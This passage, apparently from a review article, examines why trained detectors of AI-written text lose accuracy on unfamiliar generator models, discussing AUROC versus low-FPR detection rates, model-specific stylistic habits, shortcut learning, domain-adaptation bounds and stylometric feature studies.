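Part of the Opus result is due to Opus's text being harder to detect, even for the detector trained on it. Pu and colleagues correct for this by comparing each detector with the one trained on the model being tested. The Opus-trained detector is 38 points behind the one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet on Claude 4 Sonnet's text, and 37 points ahead of it on Opus's text, so the two transfer about equally well. In the other two Opus pairs, training on Opus still transfers better, by five and eight points.

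Opus belongs to a different line of Claude models from the three Sonnets, so what looks like an effect of model age could also be a difference between product lines. The evidence supports adding new models to the training set as they appear, but it doesn't support removing the old ones.

### Five unfamiliar models and almost no loss

Baidya and colleagues trained five encoders on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. They then had five other models each write 200 answers to HC3 questions and 200 to questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The models were TinyLlama-1.1B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and LLaMA-2-13B.

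On HC3 questions, the RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993, depending on which model wrote the answers, compared with 0.9994 on ChatGPT's answers. The DeBERTa detector scored only 0.499 to 0.607 on ELI5, at or near chance, whichever of the five models wrote the answers. Baidya and colleagues concluded that domain shift is "the primary generalization bottleneck".

RoBERTa lost the least on unfamiliar generators. On the smaller Qwen model's answers to HC3 questions, BERT lost 0.050 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, lost 0.085. All of these losses are far smaller than a fall from 97% to 22%.

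### How much AUROC can hide

David found that Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, had a high AUROC on GPT-4.1 text but caught almost none of it. Other generators produced similar results. On GPT-4o's news articles, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.97 and an accuracy of 91%, but it caught only 1% of the articles at a 1% FPR. On o4-mini's academic text, it had an AUROC of 0.80 and caught none.

The same can happen to a supervised classifier. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the TPR against the FPR. Suppose that at an FPR of α the TPR is *t*. To the left of α the curve is never higher than *t*, and to the right it is never higher than 1, so

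AUROC ≤ α × t + (1 − α), which means t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / α.

At a 1% FPR, this guarantees very little unless the AUROC is extremely close to 1. The last column of the table below gives a more typical value, assuming that human and AI scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

| RoBERTa's AUROC on HC3 questions | Lowest possible TPR at a 1% FPR | TPR with equal bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9994 (ChatGPT) | 94% | 99% |
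| 0.993 (best unfamiliar model) | 30% | 87% |
| 0.976 (worst unfamiliar model) | 0% | 68% |

A seemingly trivial drop in AUROC from 0.9994 to 0.976 could easily mean a drop in TPR from 99% to 68%. That is about the average loss in David's OpenAI grid.

The bell curves are only a rough guide, but Baidya and colleagues also report some measurements at a fixed TPR. When RoBERTa's threshold was set to catch 95% of Llama-3.1's answers to HC3 questions, it wrongly flagged 3% of human answers, close to what the bell curves predict. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of LLaMA-2's answers, it wrongly flagged only 0.5%, against a prediction of about 5%. LLaMA-2's answers were therefore easier to catch at a low FPR, even though their AUROC was slightly lower (0.990 against 0.993). The choice of measure explains only part of the disagreement between the studies, since RoBERTa lost very little on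 LLaMA-2 by either measure.

### Which models the studies chose

The five unfamiliar models in Baidya and colleagues' test are all open models with at most 13 billion parameters, released before 2025. David's GPT-3.5 detector also did well on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, catching 92% of its text. The detector's large losses came on the two models from April 2025. The two studies' results are compatible, because a detector trained on early ChatGPT text may work on many models from the following year or so and then fail on later ones.

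*RAID* found a similar pattern. Its ChatGPT-trained detector caught Llama 2's chat answers at least as often as ChatGPT's own but did much worse on GPT-4. Llama 2's text may also be easy to detect in general, since Baidya and colleagues found it the most consistently detectable of their five models. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) reports results for a simple zero-shot score, the probability of a text under a language model. At a 1% FPR, this score caught 5.5% of single sentences from Llama 2, 1.6% from ChatGPT and 0.7% from Claude. All three rates are poor, but Llama 2's is about eight times Claude's.

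The newest generator in the tests described here is Claude 4 Sonnet, from May 2025, which is more than a year older than today's leading models. The GPT-3.5 results suggest that a detector trained on the models in these grids could do badly on current ones. The size of the loss in accuracy is unknown, and it could be small for some models, as it was between o4-mini and GPT-4.1.

### Domain or generator?

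The claim that domain matters more relies heavily on one detector. BERT, trained on the same HC3 answers as DeBERTa, gives a very different picture:

| Answers from | BERT's AUROC on HC3 questions | BERT's AUROC on ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.917 | 0.876 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.969 | 0.973 |

BERT's score depends more on the generator than on the question set. Moving from HC3 questions to ELI5 lowers the score by at most 0.041, and the score for LLaMA-2 improves slightly. Changing the generator lowers it by up to 0.052 on HC3 and 0.097 on ELI5.

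Domain alone doesn't explain even DeBERTa's collapse. Baidya and colleagues also tested the same HC3-trained DeBERTa on answers to ELI5 questions. Its AUROC was 0.876 when Mistral-7B wrote the answers and 0.500 when TinyLlama did. The domain is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the generator or from how the researchers produced and processed its answers.

Calling ELI5 a new domain for a detector trained on HC3 is also odd, because about 69% of HC3's question-and-answer pairs come from an ELI5 collection on Reddit. A detector that fails on similar questions may be reacting to differences in formatting or answer selection. DeBERTa was also difficult to train, because lower-precision arithmetic stopped it from learning and reloading a saved copy reset part of the network to random values. The researchers worked around both problems, but the result needs repeating before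 anyone generalizes from it.

DeBERTa's errors on ELI5 fit the pattern in *MAGE*. It classified almost everything as AI, giving human answers an average score of 0.85, where 1 means AI, and Mistral's answers an average of nearly 1. RoBERTa had a milder form of the same problem, with an average of 0.41 for human answers.

The stylometric classifier, which uses 400 boosted trees, failed in the opposite way, by missing AI text. On ELI5 its average score for human answers stayed low, at 0.07, but its average for AI answers fell to 0.50, compared with 0.99 for ChatGPT's answers in HC3. Its AUROC, nearly perfect on HC3, fell to 0.863, while RoBERTa's fell only to 0.974. This test changes the generator and the domain together, so it can't show which caused the stylometric classifier's larger loss.

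Another experiment in the same benchmark suggests that the change of generator is the main cause of the loss. Baidya and colleagues trained small classifiers on frozen embeddings of answers from one of the five models at a time, then tested them on the others. On HC3 questions, a classifier trained on LLaMA-2 had an AUROC of 0.992 on LLaMA-2's answers and 0.818 on Llama-3.1's, although the two models come from the same company. The average difference between HC3 and ELI5 was under 0.03. The classifiers had little training data, with only 200 answers per model and dataset. Still, the experiment is closer to David's design than the main test is, and it also found large losses when the generator changed.

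Which matters more, a new domain or a new generator, also depends on whether the user can adjust the threshold. *MAGE* adjusted it using 0.1% of the data from the normal training domains, as few as four texts for one domain. In unfamiliar domains, this reduced the share of human texts wrongly flagged as AI from 62% to 17%, but the share of AI texts detected also fell, from 99% to 81%. With unfamiliar generators, the same adjustment raised the average of the success rates on human and AI texts only from 86.6% to 87.6%.

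Someone who moves a detector to a new domain can usually collect human texts there and see at once whether the false positive rate is too high. But checking whether the detector misses text from a new generator requires examples of that generator's output.

A narrow domain could therefore prevent many false alarms without helping a detector recognise a new model. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR, David's detectors fell from 97% to 22% even though they were trained and tested on the same kinds of text.

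## Why does a classifier learn the habits of particular models?

A supervised classifier learns whatever most easily separates its AI examples from its human ones. Every language model has its own habits, such as words it uses often and ways of laying out an answer, and these can separate the examples better than the traits that all models share. A classifier that relies on one model's habits will miss text from a model that lacks them. This can happen even when the new model's text differs from human writing just as much, but in other ways.

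### How distinctive each model is

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and used 10,000 responses from each for training and 1,000 for testing. A fine-tuned network identified the right model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% for random guessing. On pairs of models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

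To find out where the differences lay, they altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy with five models |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
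| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |

Word order adds little to a classifier's accuracy, so models seem to differ mostly in which words they use and how often. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" much less than the other models. But paraphrasing replaces many of these words and barely lowers the accuracy, which suggests that models also differ in the content they include.

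More recent models are still distinguishable. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from different families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4. A logistic regression identified the correct model 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing, although it had responses to only 799 prompts. It was still right 56% of the time after another model paraphrased the responses and the researchers removed formatting, capitalization and punctuation.

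Much of a model's signature seems to come from its training data. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) describes these signatures as slight differences in how often words and grammatical patterns occur, and reports that models from the same family often share them. Sun and colleagues could distinguish a Llama model from a Gemma model with 96.5% accuracy, but with only 59.8% accuracy after training both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Identical data don't remove the differences entirely, though. For *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), Suzuki, Ri and Takase trained three models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training texts. A classifier identified which of the three wrote a text 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

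All of these classifiers were trained to tell models apart from each other, not from human writers. Their results show that a detector could use a model's habits, but don't establish that detectors actually do. The results also don't rule out that models share many habits. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of training and then had the classifier assign Grok's responses to one of the remaining models, it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. A detector trained on ChatGPT might therefore do better on Grok than the near-perfect separation of the two models suggests.

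### Why training favours the easiest cue

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test data but fails under new conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. If several rules fit the training data equally well, the data does not show which one the developers intended.

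Training makes this worse. A text's influence on training depends on the difference between the correct label and the classifier's current estimate of the probability that the text is AI-written. For an AI text, the label is 1 and the estimate starts at 0.5, so the difference is 0.5. Once a favourite phrase has raised the estimate to 0.99, the difference is 0.01, so the text has a fiftieth of its original influence and does little to teach the classifier subtler signs of AI writing. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, for certain kinds of training data, this effect can be expected to make networks learn some predictive features and never discover others.

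In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when any one of 249 more complex features would have been enough for perfect accuracy. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the AUROC from 1 to 0.5. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), networks sometimes rely more on a less predictive feature because it is easier to extract, and deeper networks do so more. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) shows that even ordinary logistic regression can depend more on a shortcut than on a stable feature. This research used mostly synthetic data and images, so it explains why detectors might take shortcuts but doesn't measure how often they do.

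Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found an extreme case of detectors relying on formatting. In three widely used collections of scientific abstracts, the human texts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while many of the AI texts had no line breaks. A RoBERTa detector trained on any of these collections had a macro-F1 score (an average over the human and AI classes, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.995 on new texts from the same collection. On four collections without the formatting difference, it gave every text the same label and scored 0.33. Removing the formatting before training raised the score on those four collections to 0.65 on average.

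A score of 0.65 is still poor, so line breaks were only part of the problem. The four collections also differed from the training data in other ways, including the models that generated the text. A model's wording is harder for developers to remove than line breaks, and it is real evidence of AI authorship when that model wrote the text.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* tests two stylometric classifiers on text from three models released after the classifiers' training data. The results show how much performance can depend on the training data.

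| Training collection | Most important features | GPT-5.2 texts missed | DeepSeek V3.2 texts missed | Gemini 3 Pro texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN 2025 | Variety of parts of speech | 23.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| COLING 2025 | Number of paragraphs, how well the text compresses | 3.4% | 3.5% | 18.4% |

GPT-5.2 was the hardest model for one classifier and the easiest for the other, which suggests that neither GPT-5.2's text nor Gemini's is inherently hard to detect. But the comparison has a serious weakness because the COLING classifier wrongly flagged 74% of the human texts in its own test set, and a detector that flags nearly everything will miss little AI text. The two classifiers also used different learning methods.

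Models may share few traits. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test of 284 features on 27 models and ten domains, in which only measures of lexical density, the share of words that carry content, remained stable. A shared trait can even reverse. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) found that AI text imitating a particular person's style can be more varied than human text. Detectors often use variety as a sign of human writing, and in these cases they tend to label the AI text as human and the human text as AI.

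### A numerical example

An invented example shows how a classifier can be as accurate as possible on its training data and still fail on a new model. Suppose that every text has a few measured features, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 in human texts. One shared feature averages 1 in texts from every AI model. Each model also has its own habit, a feature that averages 3 in its texts and 0 in all other texts.

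For model 1, the best linear classifier weights each feature by its average shift:

score = 1 × (shared feature) + 3 × (habit 1)

Human texts have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. If the scores follow a bell curve, 1% of human texts score above 2.33 × 3.16 = 7.36, so a threshold of 7.36 gives a 1% FPR. Model 1's texts average 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and the classifier catches 80% of them. Model 2's texts lack habit 1, so they average only 1, and the classifier catches 2% of them.

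| Classifier trained on | Weights (shared feature, habit 1, habit 2) | Model 1 caught | Model 2 caught | Model 3 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| Model 2 | 1, 0, 3 | 2% | 80% | 2% |
| Models 1 and 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 51% | 51% | 3% |
| Shared feature only | 1, 0, 0 | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Retraining on model 2 brings the TPR on its text back to 80%, so this text was never harder to detect than model 1's. A classifier trained on both models has to measure two habits, but any AI text has only one of them, and the other adds noise. The threshold is now 5.46 and both models' texts average 5.5, so the classifier catches just over half of each. Model 3 has neither habit, and the TPR on its text rises only from 2% to 3%.

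A more flexible classifier, such as boosted trees, could learn to flag a text that shows *either* habit. It would catch about 72% of the text from models 1 and 2, but still only about 2% of the text from model 3, which it was not trained on.

A classifier that ignored the habits would treat every model alike, including future ones, but would catch only 9% of their text (last row of the table). A developer who judges classifiers by their results on model 1 will always prefer one that uses the habits and catches 80%.

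A classifier loses less when the shared difference is larger. If the shared feature averaged 4 in AI text instead of 1, the best classifier for model 1 would catch 99.6% of model 1's text and 81% of model 2's. A classifier trained to tell the two models apart would still be 98% accurate, similar to the figures for pairs of real models in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Distinctive habits therefore don't always cause a large loss. David's GPT-3.5 detector caught 92% of GPT-4o's text, perhaps because the two models have so much in common.

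### A limit on the error with a new generator

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general upper limit on the error of a classifier that moves from one collection of texts to another. Here the source collection S contains human texts and texts from the familiar generator, and the target collection T contains the same human texts and texts from the new one. For any classifier *h*,

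error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The theorem also has a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The error on S is the share of familiar texts that the classifier mislabels, and it is the only term that ordinary training reduces. The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two collections are for classifiers of the same type. Any two such classifiers disagree on some share of the texts in S and some share of those in T, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between these shares that any pair can produce. If some pair disagrees constantly on the new generator's texts but rarely on the familiar one's, good results on S are weak evidence of good results on T.

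The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on the two collections that any single classifier of this type can achieve. If λ is large, no such classifier performs well on both generators, whatever its training data.

Suppose half of each collection in the numerical example is human text. The classifier trained on model 1 gets 11% of S wrong. Half the divergence is 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 when both collections have the same human half. The best single linear classifier gets 12% wrong on each collection, so λ is 0.24. The limit is therefore 0.11 + 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.83, while the actual error on T is 0.49. The theorem is too loose to predict the loss, but it shows that more training on the old generator can't fix the problem, because the divergence stays the same.

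Ben-David and colleagues show that a simpler version of the divergence can be calculated from how well a classifier separates the two collections. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished ChatGPT from Claude with 99.3% accuracy, so its two error rates add up to about 1.4%. For the AI texts alone, this gives a divergence of 2 × (1 − 0.014) = 1.97 out of a possible 2. With a divergence this large, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about how a detector trained on one of these models will do on the other. The detector could still do well, because the theorem sets only an upper limit on its error. Xia and colleagues compare individual linguistic features to find the differences that matter.

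### Undetectable text and unfamiliar text

Some AI text could be so similar to human writing that no detector would work. The relevant measure is the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that an AI text does. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

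A detector's flagged texts are one such set, so its TPR can't exceed its FPR by more than TV. Applying this at every threshold and calculating the area under the resulting curve gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derived this limit and argued that detection will become harder as models come closer to human writing. If TV is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.6 or catch more than 11% of AI texts at a 1% FPR.

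Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limit in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, but point out that it applies to one sample at a time. As the number of independent samples from the same source grows, such as posts from one social media account, the distance between the human and AI collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. With enough samples, the best possible detector will succeed unless the two distributions are identical.

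The limit applies to the best possible detector, and a detector trained on another model can do much worse. In the numerical example, the TV between human text and model 2's text is 0.89, so the limit on the AUROC is 0.99, the same as for model 1. But the classifier trained on model 1 has an AUROC of 0.59 on model 2's text. More text helps this classifier too, but slowly. It would have to average its scores over 100 independent texts from model 2 to do as well as it does with one text from model 1.

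Nobody can calculate TV directly for real language models, but a detector's results give a lower bound. David's detector trained on o4-mini caught 98% of that model's text at a 1% FPR. If these rates are accurate, TV is at least 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97 for the kinds of text in that test. The text was therefore detectable, and the detector trained on GPT-3.5 caught only 22% of o4-mini's text because of its training.

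If a retrained detector also fails, the reason is less clear. The text may really be close to human writing, or the detector may be unable to represent the difference. For instance, a linear classifier on 14 stylometric features could fail on text that a fine-tuned encoder detects easily.

### Missed AI text and misjudged polishing

A new generator can't change a fixed detector's false positive rate on human-written text, because that rate depends only on the human texts, the scoring rule and the threshold. The rate can change if the developers move the threshold or retrain the detector, as the *MAGE* researchers did between their tests with familiar and unfamiliar generators. If everything else stays fixed, any additional errors in a test of purely human and purely AI text are AI texts that the detector misses.

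AI-polished text is different because the polishing model supplied some of the wording. In the numerical example, suppose that polishing gives a human text a third of a model's usual shifts. The classifier trained on model 1 would then flag 10% of the texts that model 1 polished, but only about 1% of those that model 2 polished. Where the rules allow polishing, using a model the classifier was not trained on would reduce false accusations. Real models could also increase them if they edit more heavily or if their output resembles that of the generators in the training data.

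False flags on polished text vary with the polishing model. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested 12 detectors of several types and found that, on average, they classified 46% of texts polished by LLaMA2-7B as AI-generated, but 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3. The difference isn't necessarily due to which models the detectors were trained on, because LLaMA2-7B may rewrite more. Polished text also seems to show a model's habits less clearly than text the model writes from scratch. Modarres and colleagues could identify the model only 36% of the time on rewriting tasks, compared with 95% for arguments and advice.

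Some detectors have a separate class for polished text, which can prevent many false accusations. The text-based detector in *SnapJudge* (2026) distinguished 78% of one set of polished peer reviews from human writing, but judged at most 3% of polished reviews to be AI-generated. But such a detector has to learn what polishing looks like from examples, which also come from particular models. With a new model, it could mistake polished text for generated text, or the reverse.

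## Which differences in writing go with the failures?

If a detector fails on a new generator because that generator writes differently from the training texts, it should be possible to identify the differences. Two studies from 2026 tried to. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of neural detectors and checked which measured properties of the writing changed when accuracy fell. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* used stylometric classifiers and compared the features that mattered most on two benchmarks. Both studies found differences in writing that accompany the failures, but neither found a single difference that explains most of them.

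### How to measure a shift in style

Xia and colleagues trained a detector for each of the 168 combinations of seven generators, six prompts and four domains, once with a multilingual RoBERTa and once with a small DeBERTa. Each detector was trained on about 1,500 human texts and as many AI counterparts. On new text from the same combination, accuracy was usually above 97%. The main exception was answers to questions. With the simplest prompt, RoBERTa was 85% accurate on Llama's answers, compared with about 98% on those of the three Qwen models.

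They then tested each detector on a different prompt, generator or domain, and measured 80 linguistic features in the training and test texts. For each feature,

shift = (human average − AI average in training) − (human average − AI average in testing).

Suppose that past-tense verbs make up 4% of the words in human abstracts, 3% in generator A's and 1% in generator B's. The gap between human and AI text is 1 percentage point for A and 3 for B. The shift is then 1 − 3 = −2 for a detector trained on A and tested on B, and +2 for the reverse.

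Finally, Xia and colleagues correlated the shift with accuracy across all pairs of training and test conditions. They used the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, and reported its size without the sign.

Equal losses in the two directions cancel out in this measure, because reversing a pair reverses the sign of the shift. If each detector in the example is 100% accurate on its own generator and 60% accurate on the other, the correlation is exactly 0, even though accuracy falls every time the feature shifts. If only the detector trained on A fails, the correlation is 0.82. The published correlations therefore mostly show which features go with one-sided failures, and could understate the role of style when two generators transfer badly in both directions. Correlating accuracy with the absolute size of the shift would have avoided this cancellation.

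### Past tense, "it" and the passive voice

When only the generator changed, these were the three features most correlated with accuracy for each encoder:

| Feature | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verbs | 0.416 | 0.324 |
| Personal names | 0.381 | 0.182 |
| Numerals | 0.363 | 0.157 |
| The pronoun "it" | 0.236 | 0.385 |
| Active voice | 0.194 | 0.373 |
| The pronoun "yourself" | 0.183 | 0.366 |

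Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with past tense accounts for about 17% of the variation in DeBERTa's accuracy, and one with "it" accounts for about 15% of the variation in RoBERTa's. The two top-three lists have no feature in common, although both encoders were trained on the same texts.

The clearest failure between generators was one-sided. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models did poorly on Llama's text, while transfer between the other generators was steadier. Xia and colleagues explain that Qwen and Solar have similar linguistic profiles, which differ from Llama's. But that difference is the same in both directions, so it doesn't explain why transfer is worse in one. Llama's text may be closer to human writing. A detector trained on Qwen could then draw its boundary too far from the human texts to catch Llama, while one trained on Llama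 would still catch Qwen. Even detectors trained on Llama's answers had low accuracy on them, which fits this idea. Llama is also the hardest model to detect when held out in the next section's peer-review experiment.

Changing the domain reduced accuracy more. Detectors trained on abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on product reviews or answers to questions did better on news. The passive voice had the highest correlation with accuracy across domains, at 0.296 for DeBERTa and 0.287 for RoBERTa, and abstracts contain many passives.

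Changing the prompt had little effect on accuracy except when the prompt contained three human examples. Accuracy then fell to between 80% and 89%, whether detectors were trained or tested on the resulting texts. Across all generators and domains, no feature correlated above 0.12 with accuracy on new prompts. Some individual correlations were much higher, such as one above 0.7 for the number of short sentences (ten words or fewer) in Llama's product reviews. One human review of a TV antenna had five such sentences, while Llama's six versions had zero to two each.

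### Which correlations survive correction

If 80 features unrelated to the failures are tested at the usual 5% significance level, about four will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 80 features a correlation counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 0.0625% of the time. The strength of correlation needed to pass depends on the number of pairs of training and test conditions.

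| What changed | Pairs | Highest correlation (DeBERTa, RoBERTa) | Correlation needed to pass | Features that passed (DeBERTa, RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1,008 | 0.109, 0.116 | about 0.11 | 2, 3 |
| Generator | 196 | 0.416, 0.385 | about 0.24 | 15, 28 |
| Domain | 112 | 0.296, 0.287 | about 0.32 | 0, 0 |

The correlations for past tense and "it" are easily statistically significant. The one for the passive voice isn't significant for changes of domain, so the explanation for the poor results of detectors trained on abstracts is only a conjecture. Xia and colleagues conclude that changes of domain probably involve broad differences between texts instead of one dominant cue. They may be right, but the test was also less sensitive for domains than for prompts. A correlation of 0.116 was significant for prompts, while one of 0.296 wasn't for domains, because there were nine times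 as many pairs of prompts.

Even the results that pass the correction are less certain than they look. The correction treats the 196 pairs of generators as independent, but they come from only seven generators, three of which are Qwen models of different sizes. The leading features also depend on the type of correlation. With Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values, DeBERTa's top three features for a change of generator are vocabulary variety and two readability scores, and past tense drops out.

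Correlations are higher within single domains, but chance also has a larger effect. Each domain has 49 pairs of generators, so the best of 80 unrelated features would typically reach a correlation of about 0.37. RoBERTa's best feature reached 0.68 on news but only 0.36 on answers to questions.

### Why a correlation does not show the cause

A generator that uses fewer past-tense verbs also differs from the others in its vocabulary, sentence structure and choice of content. With only seven generators, any feature on which Llama is unusual tends to correlate with failures on Llama, whether or not the detectors use it. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causes. A direct test would be to change the tense of Llama's verbs, leave everything else alone and see whether the detectors' scores change.

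Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran a test of this kind on formatting. They put line breaks in AI-written abstracts where human abstracts typically have them, without changing any words. As a control, they used the line breaks typical of AI abstracts instead. On the three arXiv collections, human-style line breaks lowered the AI scores from a public detector trained on ChatGPT's answers by 0.20 to 0.27 on average, after subtracting the effect of the control. The scores from RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing program, barely changed.

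A cue can affect a detector's decisions without explaining how well detectors transfer. Across the ten collections in the same study, a collection's effect on that public detector did not predict how badly detectors trained on the collection performed elsewhere, but ten collections are too few to rule out a connection.

Changing a single habit of wording is harder. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) re-expressed a language model's internal numbers as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any point in a text. Another model described each feature in words and then rewrote texts to remove one feature at a time. Removing the features that the detector weighted most heavily tended to change its score the most, with a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for the mixed-domain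 COLING benchmark. But the rewrites also changed other features, in one case almost as much as the intended one, so this isn't a clean test of single habits either.

### Two benchmarks, two sets of cues

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* selects the best 30 of 38 stylometric features separately for each of two benchmarks. PAN contains essays, news and fiction, and some of its human authors disguised their style. COLING's human texts come from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv and WikiHow. The study trained four classifiers on each benchmark, including a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a support vector machine (SVM), which fits the boundary with the widest margin between human and AI texts.

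It reports F1, which combines missed AI texts and false flags:

F1 = 2 × AI texts caught / (2 × AI texts caught + human texts flagged + AI texts missed).

| Classifier | Trained on PAN: F1 on PAN | Trained on PAN: F1 on COLING | Trained on COLING: F1 on COLING | Trained on COLING: F1 on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
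| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |

Most texts in both benchmarks are AI-written, so a program that flags every text gets an F1 of about 77 on the COLING test sample and 78 on PAN's validation set. The classifiers trained on PAN lose about 20 to 30 points on COLING, where none of them beats this baseline and XGBoost falls ten points below it. Those trained on COLING seem to lose nothing on PAN, but this is misleading because they score at most a few points above the baseline on either benchmark and so had little accuracy to lose. The SVM trained on PAN scored 97.3 on PAN but still flagged 6% of the human texts.

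The study used SHAP to find out what the classifiers had learned. SHAP divides each prediction among the features, crediting each with the average change in the score when its value is added to different combinations of the others. The features can then be ranked by the average size of their contributions over many texts.

This is how the study identified variety of parts of speech as the leading feature on PAN, and paragraph count and compressibility as the leading features on COLING. Both COLING features are doubtful signs of authorship. Compressibility depends on length, since short texts contain less repetition to remove. The software counts a new paragraph at every line break, so a human abstract with ten wrapped lines would count as ten paragraphs. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found line breaks in 91% of COLING's human arXiv abstracts but only 26% of the AI ones. The errors fit this explanation,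 as correctly recognised human texts had a median of 17 paragraphs, while human texts wrongly flagged as AI had a median of 1, the same as correctly flagged AI texts.

Some features even point in opposite directions on the two benchmarks:

| Average | PAN human | PAN AI | COLING human | COLING AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Modal verbs per 100 words | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
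| Discourse markers per text | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

A classifier trained on PAN can learn that infrequent use of modal verbs ("might", "should") suggests AI text, but in COLING it suggests human text. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* reports the same kind of reversal.

A measurement problem may also have contributed to the fall. The study defines part-of-speech variety as the entropy of the grammatical labels. For human texts, this averages about 2.3 in PAN and 12.0 in COLING. An entropy of 12 would require thousands of labels, and English taggers use a few dozen at most. The study therefore seems to have computed this feature, the most important one on PAN, differently for the two benchmarks. If the classifiers received those values, they would have done badly on COLING even if the writing had been identical.

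The comparison also changes the generators, prompts, domains and human texts at once. The fall from 96.9 to 67.2 shows that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere, but not how much of the loss comes from the new generators.

The study's test on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro addresses that question more directly, but the miss rates given earlier are hard to interpret. The PAN classifier's 0.4% miss rate for Gemini 3 Pro is one text out of 228. The test also included no human texts, so it could not show that the random forest trained on COLING flags most human texts as AI-written too.

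### How much surface features explain

The two studies make a good case that measurable differences in style account for part of the generalisation gap. Xia and colleagues provide the stronger evidence on generators, because they changed only the generator. But neither study shows how much of the gap style accounts for. The 17% for past tense can't be added to the shares for other features, because the features overlap and Xia and colleagues didn't fit all 80 together.

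The cues depend on the detector as well as the training data. DeBERTa and RoBERTa differed in which features went with their failures, and the four classifiers trained on PAN used the same 30 features but scored between 67.2 and 76.6 on COLING. On a third benchmark, the SVM trained on PAN had an average F1 of 64.0, while combining all four classifiers gave 94.6, so the features must have contained useful information that the SVM failed to use. A list of features that explains one detector's failures may therefore be of little help in explaining another's.

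Removing features and retraining is a more direct way to find out which ones a stylometric classifier needs. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, with 284 features, 30 models and ten domains. For each held-out family of models, they removed one group of features at a time. Only the three measures of lexical richness (variety of vocabulary) helped with every held-out family, and removing them lowered macro-F1 by 3 to 18 points.

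This is compatible with the correlations. A feature that separates human from AI text similarly for every generator will help a classifier work on new generators, while one that varies between generators, such as past tense, is more likely to correlate with its failures.

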